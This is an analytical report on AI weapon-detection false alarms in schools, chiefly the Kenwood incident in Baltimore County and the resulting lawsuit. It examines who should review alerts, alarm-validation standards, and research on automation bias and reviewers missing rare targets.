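Most of these changes rely on people remembering a rule. Retraining would probably have helped at Kenwood, where the principal seems to have misunderstood her role, but people forget training, and a principal might go years without seeing an alert that looks real. Using the app and shortening the list of recipients should be more dependable because they change what people see rather than relying on memory. None of the measures the district announced would automatically show a police dispatcher that safety staff had cancelled an alert.

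An alert brought police to Parkville High School on 7 November 2025, 18 days after the Kenwood incident and two days after a safety meeting for staff. Officers searched the school while staff kept students in a supervised area, according to *Incident 1267* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reports that police said they found no threat. The school day then resumed.

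It is unclear whether Parkville was a repeat of Kenwood. If the safety office validated the alert before calling police, the procedure worked as written, and the reviewers either made a mistake or reasonably decided to have an uncertain image checked. If somebody else called police, the district had failed to fix the problem. The public reports don't show which happened. They mention no student held at gunpoint, which suggests that a police response to a false alarm can do much less harm than the one at Kenwood.

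### The students' lawsuit

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. They accuse police of unlawfully stopping and searching them, school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence.

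*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, makes the best-known allegation, that Omnilert's system reported to the school a 90% probability of a gun. If the principal saw that figure, it might help explain why she acted, since few people would know that a 90% score can be weak evidence where guns are rare. The inspector general's published findings don't confirm the figure.

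The students also allege that over 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. This claim goes further than the inspector general, who counted only how many forwarded alerts required a call to police.

The students also accuse school officials of deploying the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", in a passage quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). That seems too strong, because three officials reviewed this alert and cancelled it within two minutes. Their argument that the protections ended with the cancellation is stronger. The inspector general also found that weak procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach police as possible active threats.

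The claim against Omnilert depends partly on whether its monitoring staff should have rejected the image. The students say the staff missed an obvious error. A company spokesperson said in October 2025 that the object looked like a gun "to most people", even to viewers who knew it wasn't one. Omnilert has declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy. The district's reviewers rejected it quickly, which gives the students' claim some support, but they also had a video, which may explain the quick rejection.

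Omnilert has also described its staff's check in two ways. In October 2025 the spokesperson said that the image "was verified and forwarded". After the students sued, the company told reporters that its system sends "anything that could be a firearm" to trained people for review. Saying that an object could be a gun is much weaker than verifying that it is one, so a school that confuses the two will trust the alerts too much.

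The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want a court order to stop the use of Omnilert's detector, or a comparable one, until the county and its schools have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends in 2027, so the district may have to decide whether to renew it before the case ends.

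Omnilert has apologised to the students, saying that what happened to them "should not have happened", but it defends its product. In a statement quoted by Fox 45, it said that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" and that the quick cancellation shows why human review matters. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), the company said that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled and that it would respond to the suit in court. The district told TMZ that it uses Omnilert in all its schools as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety. Both the district and the county police have declined to discuss the lawsuit.

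Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a missed gun. Matthews reports that a student injured in the Antioch High School shooting sued the company and the system's installer in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit what its software can detect. No court has established those allegations either. A company sued over both a missed gun and a false alarm may be reluctant to raise or lower its detection threshold.

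### Did the system operate as designed?

Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. That reasonably describes the software, which the company built to flag doubtful objects and leave the decision to people. The monitoring staff may also have acted as intended, depending on how much the image looked like a gun. The district's reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes.

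Cancelling the alert only sent recipients another message, so anyone who overlooked it could still act on the original picture. The district's official route to police included a human check, but the principal used a different route that had none.

Human review prevents harm only if cancelling an alert also stops the response, so any estimate of its benefit depends on how often cancellations fail. If a reviewer rejects 90% of false alarms but one cancellation in ten fails to stop the response, review stops only 81% of the responses to false alarms. The real failure rate in Baltimore County is probably far lower, since staff received thousands of alerts in two years and Kenwood is the only widely reported case. Even so, a failure that happens once in several thousand alerts can lead to police drawing guns on four teenagers.

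The Lawyers' Committee proposes that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call started with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who checked at 7:17 would have found that staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier. Checking only works if the caller mentions the alert or the dispatcher can match the call to it, and a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" might not be enough to make the match.

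The group would also require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception for a principal who can see a gunman, because reviewers can be wrong and a person at the scene may know more than they do. At Kenwood, the principal was relying on camera footage the reviewers had already examined, so calling the safety office first would have carried little risk and would probably have kept the police away.

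## Who should review an alert, and who should decide?

A security team that knows the site should normally confirm or cancel a gun alert and decide whether to call police. A monitoring firm can filter alerts before they reach that team and take over when nobody on the team answers. But anyone who sees a gun in person should be able to start a lockdown and call 911 without asking permission. School administrators can decide on discipline later.

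### What each role can see and know

Staff at a monitoring firm see the alert first, usually as a still image or a few seconds of video. They review it in under ten seconds, according to Omnilert's *The Promise and Limits of AI in Security*, but they know little about the site. Igbonoba reports that the school district in Robinson, Texas, has received alerts about a toy gun at a basketball game, a sword from a play and a color guard's rifle. The district's supplier, VOLT AI, employs reviewers around the world, and a reviewer on another continent is unlikely to know when a school is putting on a play.

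A monitoring firm has reason to forward anything doubtful, because a missed gun can bring a lawsuit, while the customer and the police bear most of the consequences of a false alarm. But false alarms can also lose the firm customers, and sellers make promises about them. ZeroEyes said in material for Iowa legislators that people verify its detections "to ensure no false alerts". A company that promises this has reason to count an alert about a toy gun as a success. The firm should be free to discard obvious errors, such as umbrellas, but should leave lockdowns and police calls to the customer unless nobody there answers.

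A district or site security team can open neighbouring cameras, radio a guard and check the calendar to find out whether the object is a starter's pistol or a stage prop, or whether the person holding the gun is the school's own police officer. A central office like Baltimore County's, which covers 165 schools, knows less about these things than a guard on the spot. It can also be slower. The county's reviewers took one to two minutes over the Kenwood alert, whereas Omnilert suggests a site might average eight seconds.

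The district's team has better balanced incentives than the seller, because the district has to answer to parents both for a missed gun and for a child handcuffed over a false alert. The team should therefore confirm and cancel alerts, call police and be able to order a lockdown. But many schools have no such team. Guy Bliesner, the Idaho school safety analyst, told SecurityInfoWatch that schools don't have "a bunch of people sitting in a room looking at monitors".

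A principal often knows the students and the day's events better than the central office does. But the alert arrives on a phone, perhaps during a meeting or at home, so the principal may answer in ten seconds or not at all. Principals also have a strong reason to pass alerts on, because they don't want to be the person who ignored a picture of a gun. They should be able to order a lockdown and should control discipline. They shouldn't confirm a camera alert alone, or revive a cancelled one, unless the school is so small that it has no other security staff.

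A school resource officer can check an alert in person, unlike someone watching a screen. The officer may know the student, and is armed, which matters if the gun is real. An officer on campus might get there within a minute or two, but after hours there may be no officer at the school. For their own safety, officers have reason to treat a possible gun as real until they have checked. The officer should decide how to approach the person, but should speak to the security team before calling for more police, unless the officer sees a gun or hears shots.

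Police dispatchers usually see no video and know only what callers say. They can send a car quickly and have little reason to hold back, because failing to send officers to a real gunman would be far worse for them than sending officers to a bag of crisps. They can't judge whether the object is a gun, but they control what officers hear on the way. Dispatchers should therefore be responsible for telling officers how certain the alert is and for making sure officers hear of any cancellation.

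### Should the monitoring firm call police directly?

Some sellers confirm an alert and notify police themselves. ZeroEyes' *Multi-Analytics Weapons Detection and Threat Intelligence Platform* describes former police and military staff who verify each detection and then notify the site's administrators and law enforcement. VOLT's reviewers decide whether to alert the school or local authorities. In Baltimore County, by contrast, the customer's security team confirms the alert first.

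Direct notification is faster and works at any hour. ZeroEyes says its customers saw 911 dispatch response times fall by half, on average, during active shooter drills. That is the company's own figure, and because drills include a mock attack, it can't show how many needless police visits direct notification would cause on ordinary days.

Baltimore County's record allows a rough estimate. If 2,000 alerts were forwarded in two years, as assumed earlier, notifying police directly would have produced nearly three police calls a day, when fewer than one a month was needed. Omnilert's staff might have forwarded far fewer alerts if they had known that each one would send a patrol car. But they would have had to be much stricter to bring the calls close to the number needed, and stricter review would have missed more guns.

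The delay from the second check depends on how quickly the team answers. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal contacted the resource officer. Ten seconds of extra review would lengthen a six-minute response by less than 3%, but two minutes would lengthen it by a third. Omnilert argues that human review can even speed up the response, because people who have seen many false alarms hesitate before acting on the next one. It offers no figures, although what happened in Uvalde makes the claim plausible.

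A second check also costs money. Staffing one seat around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time people. The safety director in Robinson mentioned $30,000 a year as the pay for someone who watches a camera. At that rate, one seat would cost about $126,000 a year before benefits and holidays. A small district may not be able to afford that, but a large one can spread the cost over many schools. According to Matthews, Maryland's inspector general found that Baltimore County sets aside $560,000 a year, or about $5.09 per student, for Omnilert's monitoring service.

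If a site has a staffed security office, the customer should probably confirm the alert first, and the monitoring firm should call police itself if nobody answers within 30 seconds. This wait adds at most about 8% to a six-minute response. A site without a security office may have to let the firm notify police directly, but it can still require the firm to phone someone at the school while officers are on the way.

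Police could also start driving at once and wait nearby until the security team reports, provided that a cancellation reliably reaches the patrol cars.

### What the alarm industry's scoring standard tells a dispatcher

Police already have a common scale for burglar alarms. The monitoring centre gives each alarm a level from 0 to 4 and tells the dispatcher the level, so that police can decide which calls to answer first. The scale comes from TMA-AVS-01, an alarm validation scoring standard that The Monitoring Association, a trade body for alarm-monitoring companies, began work on in 2020. The standard had accreditation from the American National Standards Institute by January 2023, according to SDM's *TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Standard Obtains ANSI Accreditation* (2023).

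| Level | What the monitoring centre knows | What the centre does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no threat, for example because the customer has cancelled | Does not call police |
| 1 | A sensor has gone off, and little else | Tries to reach the customer, then calls police if nobody clears the alarm |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably there, with unknown intent | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Someone is there and seems to threaten property | Same, unless local police and the site's instructions allow an immediate call |
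| 4 | Someone is there and seems to threaten life | Calls police at once |

In an example from The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), an operator at a monitoring centre reports a "Commercial Intrusion Alarm Level 2 with confirmed Human Presence". The operator can add the address, any weapons or burglar's tools, any sounds and whether someone is on the way to the building. If the centre later learns that there is no emergency, it must contact the police and try to cancel the response. The association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* lists nine certified monitoring companies, including ADT and SimpliSafe.

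A gun alert fits this scale badly. AVS-01 applies to alarms that go off when someone enters a building while the alarm is set, so police learn a lot from confirmation that a person is inside. That confirmation is of little use at a school at noon, when hundreds of people are inside. One of the examples for level 4, the top level, is a weapon "presented in a life-threatening manner", and software alone can supply the confirmation, so an alert that nobody has looked at could go straight to that level. If nearly every gun alert is at level 4, a dispatcher can't use the level to decide which ones to believe.

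The Monitoring Association has since published a separate standard for guns and gunshots, the *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025). It sorts alerts mainly by how well they have been confirmed. Group A is a confirmed shooting. Group B is a weapon confirmed by a person, and Group C is a weapon found by a detector but not confirmed by a person. Group D covers weaker signs of danger, such as software detecting a spoken claim to have a gun. Group E covers alerts that turn out to need no call.

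This is more useful to a dispatcher, but the order of the calls is a problem. The centre tries the customer before calling police about a weak burglar alarm, but for a weak gun alert, in Group C or D, it calls police first and contacts the site "at some time after", with the delay set by the customer's instructions or the centre's own policy. The urgency of a possible shooting is a good reason for this order, but it means that police are called before the customer can check the alerts most likely to be false. A school can change the order through written instructions, which take precedence over the standard. Any school whose monitoring firm follows the standard should find out what its instructions contain.

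The wording is also confusing. The standard defines Group C alerts as unconfirmed, yet its model script for them has the operator announce an "Analytics Confirmed" threat. It also lets software confirm Group B alerts, even though that group is titled "Human confirmed". "Human confirmed" may mean either that the customer vouched for the alert or that a monitoring centre employee looked at a picture. A dispatcher who hears "confirmed" could easily believe that someone at the school has seen a gun. A school could avoid this by requiring plain words in its instructions, such as "our operator has seen the video, but nobody at the school has checked".

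The standard does require centres to keep the reasons for each decision for at least 12 months and to audit a random sample of alerts at least every 90 days. If fewer than 80% of the sampled alerts were in the right group, the centre must retrain staff or fix the system. The sample can be as small as five, so a centre that got one of the five wrong would pass.

Both standards are voluntary, and neither would have changed the call that sent police to Kenwood, because a police officer made that call rather than a monitoring centre.

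### The school resource officer's double position

The National Association of School Resource Officers (NASRO, 2021) describes a school resource officer as a law enforcement officer, a safety educator and an informal counsellor. A gun alert can bring these roles into conflict. An officer who chats with a student every morning may recognise him on the screen and resolve the alert with one question. But the same officer can arrest him if the answer sounds wrong, and what he says may become evidence. Knowing a student can also mislead an officer, who may be quicker to see a gun in a blurred picture of someone they arrested last year.

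The National Association of School Resource Officers (NASRO) advises against involving officers in routine discipline. Its director wrote that formal discipline "belongs solely in the hands of educators", in a statement carried by POLICE Magazine's *NASRO Releases Statement on Federal School Policing Recommendations* (2016). *National Association of School Resource Officers Reaffirms Best Practices* (2026) repeats that officers are there for safety, mentorship and prevention, not routine discipline. NASRO has also told Maryland legislators that it supports barring officers from routine discipline. The main reason, according to Education Week (2023), is that research has found students of colour and students with disabilities are more likely to face overly harsh penalties when officers get involved.

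The word "routine" doesn't make clear who should handle lesser offences found in a search. Bringing a gun to school is not routine, and an officer isn't expected to leave it to the principal. But most searches after an alert will find no gun, and some will find a vape or a phone the student shouldn't have. If the officer handles those offences, a student may end up dealing with police over a vape because a camera mistook an umbrella for a gun. The officer should leave them to an administrator. Having a knife or drugs may be a crime that the officer can't ignore, so the school and police need to agree in advance which offences the officer will handle.

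That agreement belongs in the memorandum of understanding between the police department and the school, which NASRO (2015) calls essential. The Kenwood officer called the precinct because school was over, so the memorandum should also cover alerts that arrive after hours. NASRO (2020) and other national groups asked for a yearly review of each officer programme, with data that schools can break down by race and gender. Schools with AI detectors could count every stop and search that began with an alert, including those that found nothing.

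The Center for Policing Equity, a research and advocacy group, told Education Week that police in schools are not an effective way to make students safe, particularly Black and brown students. A school without an officer still needs to handle gun alerts, so its procedure can't depend on having one.

### Decision rights for one gun alert

A large school district could divide the decisions like this. The time limits are suggestions, and each district would need to test them.

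| Decision | Who makes it | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the gun | District security team | The monitoring firm may discard obvious errors before the team sees them |
| Lock down the building | Security team or principal, once the team has confirmed the alert | Any member of staff who sees a gun or hears shots may start a lockdown alone |
| Call police | Security team | Any witness may call 911. Someone who has seen only the alert calls the security team first |
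| Cancel the alert | Security team, after watching the video | A cancellation does not override a witness who reports a gun |
| Act if nobody answers | A second reviewer after 15 seconds, then the monitoring firm after 30 | The firm calls police if its staff clearly see a gun, and tells the dispatcher that nobody at the school has checked |
| Announce the cancellation | Whoever cancelled the alert | It goes to everyone who got the alert, and by phone to the dispatcher if anyone has called police |

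The most important distinction is between someone who sees a gun and someone who sees only an alert. People could die if a teacher who sees a man with a rifle has to wait for approval. Ron Self of CENTEGIX, which sells panic badges for school staff, told SecurityInfoWatch that the person closest to an incident is still "the fastest and most reliable sensor in the building". Self has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is sound for someone who is at the scene.

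Reviewers also need an option between confirming and cancelling. If the image is unclear, they can keep the outside doors locked, check other cameras and ask a guard or officer to look from a distance. Without that option, a careful reviewer will tend to confirm doubtful images, and the police will have to find out with guns drawn whether the threat is real.

The fallback needs reviewers who are unlikely to be unreachable at the same time. If two reviewers each answer in time for 90% of alerts, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail to answer in time for only 1%. But if both depend on the same Wi-Fi network or are in the same meeting, the figure could be close to 10%. The second reviewer should therefore be in another building and get the alert by another route. If the monitoring firm's staff also can't tell what the object is, they should keep calling people at the school, because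 neither an unclear picture nor an unanswered phone is evidence of a gun.

A cancellation has to reach people who may already be acting on the alert. It should replace the picture with a full-screen notice. Staff who forward an alert should send a link to the live version, never a screenshot, which wouldn't update. Everyone who received the alert should acknowledge the cancellation, and the security team should phone anyone who doesn't.

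Phoning each recipient is practical only if the list is short. Phoning 15 people, the number who received the Kenwood alert, would take one person seven and a half minutes at 30 seconds a call, longer than police took to arrive. Phoning three would take a minute and a half. The call to the dispatcher should come first, and the person who cancelled the alert should stay on the line until the dispatcher says that the officers have heard about the cancellation. Police may still send someone to check, but those officers would know that the school's reviewers had found no gun.

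This scheme needs changes in other settings. In a hospital, clinical leaders would need a say in lockdowns because a locked door can delay care. Flagged writing seldom needs a response within seconds, so a threat assessment team can review it instead.

### What training each role needs

Security staff who review alerts need the most training. Omnilert recommends teaching them how the model works, what commonly causes its errors, how to recognise threatening behaviour, who may carry a weapon on the site, and how to communicate with people there and with outside agencies. They should also practise cancelling an alert after police have set off, because miscommunication does the most harm at that point.

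The monitoring firm's staff need the site's instructions and an up-to-date list of events with props or ceremonial rifles. They also need practice saying they are unsure. VOLT's chief executive told Igbonoba that the company tries to make the judgment unambiguous enough for a "quick, split-second decision". That works when the object is clearly an umbrella, but a reviewer who has learned only to decide quickly may guess when the picture is poor.

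A short training session is enough for principals, as long as it includes deputies and anyone who runs evening activities. They need to know where an alert's status appears, whom to phone about it, and that they can lock down based on what they see themselves. The district should record who attended, which Baltimore County could not show it had done.

School resource officers already take a basic course, which NASRO requires to be 40 hours, and they typically have three or more years of police experience, according to a principals' association brief, *School Resource Officers and Law Enforcement in Schools Policy Brief 2026* (2026). Schools with detectors should add the local false alarm figures to that training, because an officer who knows how rarely an alert needs police will approach a student differently from one who believes the software has found a gun.

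Dispatchers can earn continuing education credit for a course on AVS-01, but that standard covers burglar alarms. For gun alerts, they need to learn to ask whether the caller saw the gun or only a picture of it, whether anyone at the site has checked, and what number to call for the security team.

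## How good are people at catching a detector's mistakes?

On 9 December 2025, police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, because ZeroEyes' software had mistaken a clarinet for a gun. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), human reviewers checked the image and confirmed the threat before alerting police, and the school went into a "Code Red" lockdown.

The mistake was easier to make than it sounds. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) quotes a police report describing a boy in camouflage and a tactical vest, holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". He had dressed up for a themed day at school. That explained the costume to anyone who knew about the day, but it made him look more like a gunman to an analyst who saw only the image.

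A second look at the school's cameras settled the question, and the dispatcher told the responding officers that the object was probably an instrument. At Kenwood, the correction did not reach the officers in time.

The superintendent said the safety system had worked as intended. Kylee Ciullo, a parent, agreed that ZeroEyes "did its job", because what happened was "serious enough that a professional thought the school should go into lockdown". This view has a reasonable basis, because if an analyst can't rule out a rifle, cancelling the alert could lead to deaths, while forwarding it leads to a brief lockdown and a police visit. But an analyst's confirmation is good evidence of danger only if the analyst would have rejected most harmless objects, and experiments give some reasons to doubt that analysts would.

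### Following the software's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much a verdict sways people comparing faces. They gave 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for some and to a human for the rest. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels carried no information.

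Without a label, volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 19% of the time. This rose to 25% when the label said "same person" and fell to 17% when it said "different people". Volunteers recognised a true match 72% of the time with the label "same person" and 66% of the time with "different people".

The labels could have distracted people from the faces, or they could have changed how much resemblance people required. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgments, separates these explanations. If H is the share of true matches a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, then

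d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, meaning how well a person tells matching pairs from non-matching ones, and c is the criterion, meaning how much evidence the person needs before accepting a match. Sensitivity barely differed between conditions, at 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people". But the criterion was 0.05 with "same person" and 0.27 with "different people", so volunteers needed less resemblance to accept a match when the pair was labelled "same person". If gun reviewers behave the same way, telling them to look harder may not help much.

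The volunteers had less trust in other people's ability to identify faces than in a computer's, yet both swayed them equally. An analyst's "verified" label on an alert may therefore sway a school security officer as much as the software's verdict swayed the analyst.

These were untrained volunteers judging faces with nothing at stake, and the rise from 19% to 25% is modest. The algorithm's influence may be stronger when the picture is poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm swayed people more when masks covered part of the faces. A small, dark object in a camera frame could have a similar effect.

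In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants each saw 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds a pair, and judged whether each pair showed the same person. After each judgment, they saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. The researchers had told them how accurate the system was. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but anyone who copied the system every time would have scored 92.3%.

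Across all participants, the system gave a wrong verdict 774 times, and in 138 of those cases the participant abandoned a correct answer to follow it. Participants abandoned a wrong answer to follow a correct verdict 1,513 times, so switching to the system's answer helped about 11 times as often as it hurt.

That ratio depends on the system usually being right. In Baltimore County, fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a warranted police call. If reviewers tend to believe such a detector, the main effect will be that they confirm false alarms they would otherwise have cancelled.

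Participants were also easiest to mislead when they were unsure. If their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% if they had felt certain. They changed their answers more often after two seconds of viewing than after ten. Hua and colleagues found no clear sign that hurrying made people accept more of the system's errors, but their experiment included only two errors at each time limit and could easily have missed such an effect. ZeroEyes says its analysts can check an image in under a second.

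The participants did worse than the system would have done alone, but that doesn't show that gun alerts should go without human review. In Baltimore County, reviewers remove most of the false alarms, though it is much less clear how many real guns they also reject.

### Missing what hardly ever appears

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see. In a 2005 study of simulated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing learn to stop looking sooner.

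Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening and 12% in the later session.

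People miss very rare targets even more often. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In Baltimore County, flags that warrant a police call are even rarer, at under 0.04%.

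A gun reviewer has an easier task than a baggage screener in one respect, because the software has already found the suspicious object. But rarity affects judgment even when people don't have to search. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people compared faces side by side. Participants missed nearly 50% of mismatches when only one pair in ten was mismatched, compared with 25% when half the pairs were. Marking the object for the reviewer probably reduces the effect of rarity but doesn't remove it.

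Some of these misses come from people pressing the wrong button. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses disappear when people can correct their last answer. Someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row may press it again before noticing the gun. An undo button for cancelled alerts would be a cheap feature to add as a precaution.

Fatigue may cause further misses. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in vigilance experiments like this one vanishes at once, whereas a screener's image stays up until the screener moves on. A guard watching live screens is in much the same position as Mackworth's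 volunteers. This is less true of an analyst who looks at a saved image after each alert, although a long night shift could still make the analyst careless.

Automation bias leads reviewers to confirm too many alerts, and the rarity of real weapons leads them to cancel too many. These errors don't offset each other, because the same reviewer might confirm an alert for a clarinet that looks like a rifle and later cancel one for a real pistol that looks like the phones in the last hundred false alerts.

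### What reviewers add to gunshot detection

The largest field record of people reviewing weapon alerts comes from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that SoundThinking sells to cities. After the software classifies a noise, a company employee listens to the recording, looks at its waveform, and either dismisses it or sends police an alert. The whole process should take less than 60 seconds. The reviewer's job isn't easy, because firecrackers, backfiring cars and nail guns can sound like gunfire, according to *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a critical law review article.

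ShotSpotter said in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with its software more than 90% of the time, the Associated Press reported. This figure doesn't show how well reviewers catch mistakes, because it could be that high whether the software was usually right or the reviewers usually deferred to it. Overruling the software doesn't prove skill either. In one Chicago case, the software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it a gunshot. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data to help charge Michael Williams with murder, and he spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

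The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* counted 940 alerts in June 2023, all of which had passed the company's review. After arriving at the scene, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Across the eight months sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

As in Chicago, some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been real gunfire. Precision that month was between 13%, if none of the 771 was real, and 95%, if all of them were. The police department argues that some shootings are confirmed later, but it doesn't collect data on how many.

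SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* explains that the company calculates accuracy from possible errors its clients report. But an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong, so the calculation may leave out many false alarms.

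The New York audit also gives a rare indication of how many real shootings reviewers reject. In Manhattan in 2022, the company sent police 1,518 alerts. Police also told the company of 57 shootings that its sensors had picked up but its reviewers or software had dismissed. If between 8% and 20% of the Manhattan alerts were confirmed shootings, as in the city as a whole, the company alerted police to about 120 to 300 confirmed shootings. It would then have dismissed between a sixth and a third of the confirmed shootings that its sensors detected. This estimate is rough, and the audit doesn't separate the reviewers' errors from the software's, but the rate is far above the 2% assumed for reviewers in the earlier comparison of expected harms.

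Cities disagree about whether the alerts are worth having. A Pittsburgh audit, *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), found that they were about as productive as 911 calls and that police responded to them much faster. Hoodline (2026) reports that New Orleans police recommended against a long-term contract in March 2026, partly because they doubted that the system added much to 911 calls. Neither finding shows whether the reviewers improve on the software. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether they do and that the company should run a validation study.

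Having more people handle an alert doesn't necessarily add another check. Under the NYPD's (2026) policy, an operations employee receives the company's alert and notifies the communications section, where someone enters the job by hand for a dispatcher to assign. As the policy describes it, these employees pass the alert on, and only the company's reviewer decides whether the sound was a gunshot.

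### Why reviewers confirm too much when only misses are punished

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance q that the object is a gun. Let M be the blame for cancelling an alert about a real gun, and F the blame for confirming a harmless object. Cancelling carries an expected blame of qM, and confirming carries (1 − q)F. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame therefore confirms whenever

q > F / (F + M)

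If M is 99 times F, the reviewer confirms anything with more than a 1% chance of being a gun. If nobody blames reviewers for false alarms, F is zero, and they confirm everything that could conceivably be a gun. A site that weighed the harms would also want reviewers to confirm some doubtful images, but it wouldn't treat a false alarm as harmless.

New York's contract with ShotSpotter created this incentive for a whole company. It required a score of at least 90%, calculated as

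alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed by the sensors + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms count as alerts sent, so they raise the score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, its sensors missed 25 shootings, and it wrongly dismissed five more. Its score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more shootings. There is no evidence that the company sent alerts to raise its score, but it had no reason under the contract to hold back doubtful ones.

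The comptroller's audit instead judged the alerts by how many led to confirmed shootings. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company contends the audit focused on the wrong metrics. The company has a point, because a firm judged only by confirmed shootings might start dismissing real gunfire that police would struggle to prove. A contract needs to count both false alerts and real gunfire that the firm dismissed.

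The same is true for individual reviewers. Here are two invented ones, each looking at 2,500 flags that include one real gun.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of confirming a real gun | 95% | 85% |
| Chance of confirming a harmless object | 60% | 5% |
| False alarms passed on | About 1,500 | About 125 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.7 |

B is much better than A at telling guns from other objects, but misses three times as many guns because B is more reluctant to confirm. A manager who counts only misses will therefore prefer A. In the standard signal detection model, B could confirm 95% of guns, as A does, by requiring less evidence, and would still confirm only about 15% of harmless objects. The manager could get that result by telling B to forward more doubtful images, but would first have to measure both misses and false alarms to know that B was the better reviewer.

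### Hiding the verdict and adding a second reviewer

Hiding the software's score until the reviewer has answered should reduce automation bias. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could decide without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a third party could then combine the two. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which statistically combining independent decisions outperformed either the person or the machine alone. But their own participants answered first and still abandoned correct answers after seeing the machine's verdict. The reviewer's first answer therefore has to count toward the final decision, and not just be something they can revise after seeing the software's result.

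If reviewers do see the software's output, a score may be better than a verdict alone. Mueller and colleagues had Londoners judge 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them mismatched, with help from a recognition system that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. However, a gun detector's score can also mislead reviewers where guns are rare.

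Even if the score is hidden, reviewers know the software flagged the image, since that is why they are looking at it. A monitoring firm could weaken this clue by mixing in frames the software did not flag.

A second reviewer can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In Howard's experiment, volunteers who saw no labels accepted 70% of true matches and 19% of false ones. If two such people judged separately and their errors were unrelated, their combined error rates would depend on the rule for combining their answers.

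| Rule | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 19% |
| Both must accept | 49% | 4% |
| Either may accept | 91% | 34% |

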